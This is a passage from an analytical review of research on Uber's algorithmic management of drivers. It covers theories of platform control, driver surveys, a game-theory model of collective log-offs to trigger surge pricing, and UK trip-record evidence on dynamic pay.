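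Stark and Pais's most interesting argument is that platforms are not hierarchies. Large industrial firms had stable rules, and workers could use their skill and seniority to predict their future pay and rank. Platforms keep changing their terms, pay formulas and rating criteria, often without notice. Stark and Pais regard the resulting uncertainty as a means of control. If they are right, the tension over compensation comes from how platforms control workers rather than from poor communication, and platforms that followed Möhlmann and Henfridsson's advice to share more information would give up some of their power.

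A hierarchy also has supervisors who answer to someone, whereas platforms rely on a triangle of owner, worker and customer. Suppose a passenger gives a driver three stars because he took a slow route. Her rating concerns one trip, and she has no authority over him. The software adds it to hundreds of others, his average falls below the limit and he loses access to the app. The passenger did not dismiss him, and Uber can say it only acted on what customers reported. Stark and Pais argue that responsibility can be denied at every step in this way.

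Stark and Pais therefore reject the idea that platforms are a blend of market and hierarchy. Such a blend should have the negotiable terms of a market and the stable rules of a hierarchy, but platforms offer neither. Two-part theories also tend to leave out the customers, who do much of the evaluating and whom they see as the platforms' political allies against regulation.

In *Principles of Algorithmic Management*, Stark and Vanden Broeck extend the criticism to definitions that, like the one in the 2021 paper, refer to functions managers traditionally performed. They object that algorithms also do things no manager did before. Uber's pricing is arguably an example, since no taxi dispatcher recalculated fares for each neighborhood from one minute to the next.

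A defender of the 2021 paper could reply that co-optation describes Uber less well than it describes many other platforms. Stark and Pais emphasize rankings, where sellers compete to appear near the top of a list. This fits eBay or Airbnb, where customers choose from many offers, but an Uber passenger normally takes the driver the app sends. Drivers get one request at a time and risk a penalty for refusing too many, so each request is close to a command. Stark and Pais exempt Amazon's warehouses from their theory because there is no triangle and control is direct. Uber's dispatch system seems to fall somewhere between those warehouses and eBay.

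Co-optation is also a very broad concept. It covers both people who post photographs on Facebook and people who drive 50 hours a week to pay the rent, and it is little help in predicting what either group will do when the terms get worse. The 2021 theory is more informative because it connects what drivers do with how they see the company. Drivers can treat Uber as a trading partner or as something like an employer, even if a sociologist would call it neither.

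The two sides also overlap. Möhlmann and colleagues used the idea of a meta-organization, which is already distinct from an ordinary market or firm. Stark and Vanden Broeck expect real organizations to mix bureaucratic and algorithmic structures, because old structures do not disappear immediately.

The reply is weakest on customers. The four responses in the 2021 paper all concern what a driver does toward Uber, but drivers also direct effort toward passengers. Jiang and colleagues, in their overview of earlier research, cite a 2022 study by Cameron and Rahman in which workers tried to shape their dealings with customers and asked them for good ratings. A driver who asks a passenger for five stars is not leaving Uber or protesting against it, and he may feel no loyalty to it either. He could count as bypassing the rating system, but only if that category is broad enough to include ordinary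 politeness.

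## What surveys, an experiment and trip records add

*The Effects of Technological Supervision on Gig Workers* (Norlander, Jukic and colleagues, 2021) compares driving for Uber with other ways of driving passengers for a living, which the 2021 interview study did not do.

### Uber next to taxis and limousines

An initial survey covered 50 drivers, some working for UberX, Uber's standard service, and others driving taxis. The UberX drivers felt significantly more organizational control. The two groups did not differ significantly in motivation, enjoyment of the work or how far it met their psychological needs.

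The first result fits the idea that drivers experience Uber as an organization and not just a marketplace. But drivers choose between Uber and taxi work, and those who choose Uber may differ from taxi drivers in ways that affect their answers. With only 25 drivers in each group, the survey could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.8 standard deviations, so finding no difference in motivation is weak evidence that the groups are equally motivated.

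The second study, by Norlander and colleagues, dealt with the problem of choice by questioning 79 limousine drivers who sometimes took work through UberBlack, Uber's premium service. Each driver was randomly assigned to answer questions about driving either for Uber or for the limousine company. Since all of them did both kinds of work, differences between the two groups' answers should reflect the jobs more than the people.

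Drivers who answered about Uber reported more enjoyment and more market control, which in organization theory means steering people through prices and competition instead of orders. Both differences were modest, and motivation and needs satisfaction did not differ. Norlander and colleagues conclude that the large differences between Uber drivers and established drivers are selection effects, meaning that the two jobs attract different people. If they are right, the extra organizational control in the first survey may have more to do with who drives for UberX than with Uber's software.

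Uber seemed more like an organization when compared with taxi driving, and more like a market when compared with a limousine company. One would expect both results if Uber fell between the two, so together they don't show that it controls drivers as a market and as an organization at once. Neither study found both increases in the same drivers. The evidence from the comparison with the limousine company is better because it comes from the experiment. But those drivers had the limousine company to go back to, and someone who depends on Uber for the rent might feel its orders more strongly.

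### Legitimacy, stress and transparency

Larger surveys looked at how drivers react to control. In *Algorithmic control and gig workers*, Wiener, Cram and Benlian (2021) used answers from 621 Uber drivers to study whether they meant to stay with the platform and whether they used workarounds. They found that whether drivers considered a form of control legitimate, or acceptable, was central to the link between control and both outcomes.

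Two drivers might both dislike not seeing a passenger's destination, but one might accept the rule as fair to passengers while the other feels tricked and looks for a way around it. Like sensemaking, this judgment of fairness comes between a tension and the driver's response to it, and it may help explain why the same rule leads to different behavior.

Cram, Wiener and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the Impact of Algorithmic Control on Uber Drivers' Technostress*, surveyed 621 Uber drivers in the United States. They separated control into gatekeeping and guiding. Roughly, gatekeeping determines who gets access to work, and guiding directs people while they do it. They also separated two kinds of stress from technology: challenge stressors, which people experience as a chance to achieve something, and threat stressors, which they expect to harm them. The two articles have the same sample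 size and three researchers in common, so they very probably used the same survey and should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

Gatekeeping and guiding were each associated with more good stress and more bad stress. This is the closest the survey research comes to the tension described in the 2021 study, but it also complicates the theory a little. If control alone is associated with both kinds of stress, drivers' mixed feelings do not have to come from a clash between matching and control.

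Cram and colleagues also dispute the assumption that transparency can reduce the harm from threat stressors. This counts against Möhlmann and Henfridsson's advice that companies should explain more to workers. A driver who knows which rating would get his account closed may worry just as much as one who doesn't. But the survey only compared drivers who found the system more transparent with those who found it less so. Testing the advice would require giving an explanation to some drivers and withholding it from others.

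Both articles rely on drivers' reports about themselves. A driver who has had a bad week may describe the app as controlling, call it unfair and say he plans to quit, and these answers will be correlated whether or not one caused the other. Causation could also run in the opposite direction, since a driver who already uses workarounds has a reason to decide that the rules are illegitimate. Drivers who say they intend to stay may still leave, and some may hesitate to admit to tricks that could get them deactivated.

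### Do drivers log off together to raise fares?

One workaround should be visible in evidence other than questionnaires. In August 2017, the University of Warwick press release *Uber drivers are gaming the system and even going offline en masse*, about the research by Möhlmann, Zalmanson and Henfridsson, reported that drivers organized mass "switch-offs". With few drivers online, the software would detect a shortage and start surge pricing.

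The release's only evidence for this claim was the forum exchange about mass deactivations. The driver who opened that exchange with "Guys stay logged off until surge" also said that manipulation happened every week. The exchange shows that a driver proposed the tactic and believed others used it, but not that anyone logged off or that a fare rose. Solman called some of the forum material "anecdata". *Your Private Driver*, an online commentary, was much harsher, arguing that drivers had long talked about the idea but had never got enough people to take part.

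Better evidence came from Reagan National Airport in Washington, where local news reports in 2019 described drivers switching off their apps together in the evening and switching them on again when the fare had gone up. In *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect in Uber's prices. They split each fare into a base cost, which depends on time and distance, and a surge fee. On evenings at the airport, the base cost was steady while the surge fee repeatedly jumped and fell back. These jumps had no apparent correlation with the number of seats on arriving planes, which the researchers used to estimate demand.

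They also used game theory to work out when the tactic pays. In their simplest model, two drivers compete for an average of between one and two passengers. If both stay online, they share the passengers at the normal fare. If one goes offline, the fare rises somewhat, but the other driver gets the first passenger and the offline driver gets only what is left. If both go offline, the fare rises to its maximum, and the drivers go back online and share the passengers before the software can lower it.

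The following numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the model. The normal fare is $20, and the surge fee can be as much as $10. The drivers keep the whole fare, and the price doesn't deter any passengers.

| Average number of passengers | Each driver's expected earnings if both stay on | If only one goes off: online driver / offline driver | Each driver's expected earnings if both go off |
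|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $12.00 | $21.67 / $4.33 | $18.00 |
| 1.6 | $16.00 | $23.75 / $14.25 | $24.00 |
| 1.8 | $18.00 | $24.44 / $19.56 | $27.00 |

With 1.2 passengers, both drivers would earn more by logging off together, but each does better by staying on whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the plan should collapse. With 1.6 passengers, a driver's best choice depends on whether he trusts the other to log off. If he does, he should log off too, because $24.00 is better than $23.75. If he expects the other to stay on, he should stay on. With 1.8 passengers, logging off is better whatever the other driver does, so they don't need an agreement.

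Passengers can make the tactic unprofitable by refusing the higher fare. If half of them refused the $30 fare in the last row, each driver could expect to earn only $13.50, less than the $18.00 from staying online. Schröder and colleagues therefore suggest better public transport and shared rides. They doubt that a cap on surge fees would work, and calculate that it could even encourage the tactic where passengers are very sensitive to price.

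The model also helps to place collective log-offs, which look partly like a strike and partly like market behavior in the 2021 classification. When demand is high enough, each driver who goes offline is following his own interest, and logging off is a form of bypassing. At moderate demand, drivers have to trust one another, and an appeal like the one on the forum might decide whether they log off together. When demand is low, they would need something like a union's discipline to stay offline.

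To see whether the pattern existed elsewhere, Schröder and colleagues recorded about 28 million price estimates on 137 routes in 59 urban areas between May 31 and June 25, 2019. Several places, including Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai, had frequent, sharp surges like those at Reagan National. Brussels and Johannesburg had no significant surge activity on the routes studied, and San Francisco's airport had strong but infrequent surges.

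These data contain fares but not the number of drivers online, so they cannot show who caused a surge. The end of a concert or a sudden shower could also raise the price for a few minutes. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that some surges in these cities may not have been artificial. The log-offs at Reagan National are well supported by both news reports and price records. The claim that drivers elsewhere did this regularly is plausible but unproven, and the only evidence for the weekly switch-offs mentioned on the forum in 2017 is still one driver's account.

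### What trip records from Britain show about pay

Drivers earn more by logging off only if they receive a good part of the higher fare. In Britain, Uber loosened the link between fares and drivers' pay in 2023. It had previously calculated fares from time and distance and kept a fixed commission, first 20 percent and later 25 percent. The new system, which Uber called dynamic pricing, set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, so a surge in the fare no longer had to bring a similar rise in the driver's pay.

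Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, studied the change using Uber's own records. British law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and 258 drivers contributed theirs through Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that campaigns for platform workers. These records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

The drivers' hourly earnings depend on whether waiting time counts as work. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available. Uber pays them only from the moment they accept a trip until they drop off the passenger. With waiting time included, average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation and before costs such as fuel. Without waiting time, it fell only from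 £37.01 to £35.91.

The first drop is 14 percent and the second is 3 percent, so most of the loss came from waiting. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a request than carrying passengers. Some of them blamed Uber for recruiting too many drivers, which costs the company little because it does not pay for waiting time. But a driver may look idle in Uber's records while he is choosing between its app and a rival's, and most drivers in Möhlmann and colleagues' project used several apps.

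Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Those 21 tended to accept more of the trips Uber offered, although the difference was not large. In a workshop, one driver said he suspected that turning down requests led to fewer offers, and described this as "indirectly forcing the driver to accept". The records fit his suspicion but don't confirm it, since drivers who accept more trips also spend less time waiting.

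Uber's average share of the fare per trip stayed at 25 percent, but its median share rose to 29 percent. On some trips it took more than half, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It generally took a larger share of expensive trips. For example, if Uber kept 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, its average share per trip would be 25 percent, but it would have kept £17 of the £50 total, or 34 percent.

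This helps explain another of Binns and colleagues' results. The amount Uber kept from each hour of a driver's paid time, before its other costs, rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. The earlier period includes the pandemic, and if the figures are not adjusted for inflation, part of the increase reflects higher prices. The data also have a gap for the year just before dynamic pricing, because Uber changed how it recorded fares.

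### Could drivers still predict their pay?

Binns and colleagues tested this by training statistical models to estimate a trip's pay from more than 60 details, such as its distance, duration and day of the week. They trained each model on one year's trips and tested it on another's. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the model did no better than guessing the average, and a negative score means it did worse. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on trips in 2022, but a model trained on 2022 scored −54 on trips in 2023. Binns and colleagues conclude that drivers' accumulated knowledge of what a trip should pay may have lost its value.

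Their full results are less clear than this. A model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on trips in 2023, and one trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on trips in 2024, so dynamic pricing probably did not make all earlier experience useless. A score of −54 may reflect an unstable model or the changes in Uber's records more than pay itself. A model trained on 2023 also scored 0.89 on 2024, so the new system did follow regular patterns. A single driver would find these patterns much harder to see than researchers with data from 258 drivers.

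The findings on Uber's share matter more for the tension over compensation. Möhlmann and colleagues' interviewees complained about opaque pay when Uber still had a published commission in many places. With dynamic pricing, Uber removed passengers' fares from British drivers' weekly statements and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. Drivers could still choose their hours, but with less information. They suspected that Uber sometimes took half the fare, and on some trips it did. The records do not settle whether Uber held back rides from drivers close to a bonus, as drivers had suspected earlier.

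They do suggest a limit to what transparency can achieve. Under a fixed commission, drivers and Uber both earned more when passengers paid more. Showing drivers each fare today would let them see when Uber took a large share, but it would not restore that common interest in higher fares.

### Uber's reply and the case in Amsterdam

In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber said that it did "not recognise the figures" and that some claims were "totally false". It said that drivers see what they will earn before they accept a trip, and that its average weekly share had been stable for several years, though the share varied between weeks and drivers.

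The point about the average agrees with what Binns and colleagues found, but they object that an average hides what happens on individual trips. Uber began showing drivers its weekly share around the end of 2024, but it calculates the figure after subtracting passenger discounts and outside fees, which the researchers did not do. Seeing the pay in advance helps a driver decide whether to take a trip, but he still doesn't know whether a better one will come along in ten minutes.

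The study also has weaknesses. Britain has about 100,000 Uber drivers, and the 258 who requested their data may have had more trouble with the company than most. Worker Info Exchange helped to design the research, and James Farrar, the former driver who runs it, had already fought Uber over drivers' legal status. The payment records came from Uber, though, so they are much harder to slant than questionnaire answers. Binns and colleagues accept that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time.

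A court may now examine the question. Richardson (2026) reported in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* in September 2026 that Worker Info Exchange International had filed a claim in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries. Oxera, a consultancy the organization commissioned, estimated that affected British drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 and that their real hourly pay had fallen by £3.44. The hourly figure is close to the £3.14 fall that Binns and colleagues measured, but the two estimates cover different periods and both involve the same campaign. They also start from different events. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* traces the change to 2020, when Uber began fixing prices before each trip.

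The claimants argue that Uber's pay and dispatch systems make automated decisions that significantly affect drivers, in breach of European data protection law. They are asking the court to treat dispatch and pricing, which Möhlmann and colleagues classify as matching, as decisions about workers.
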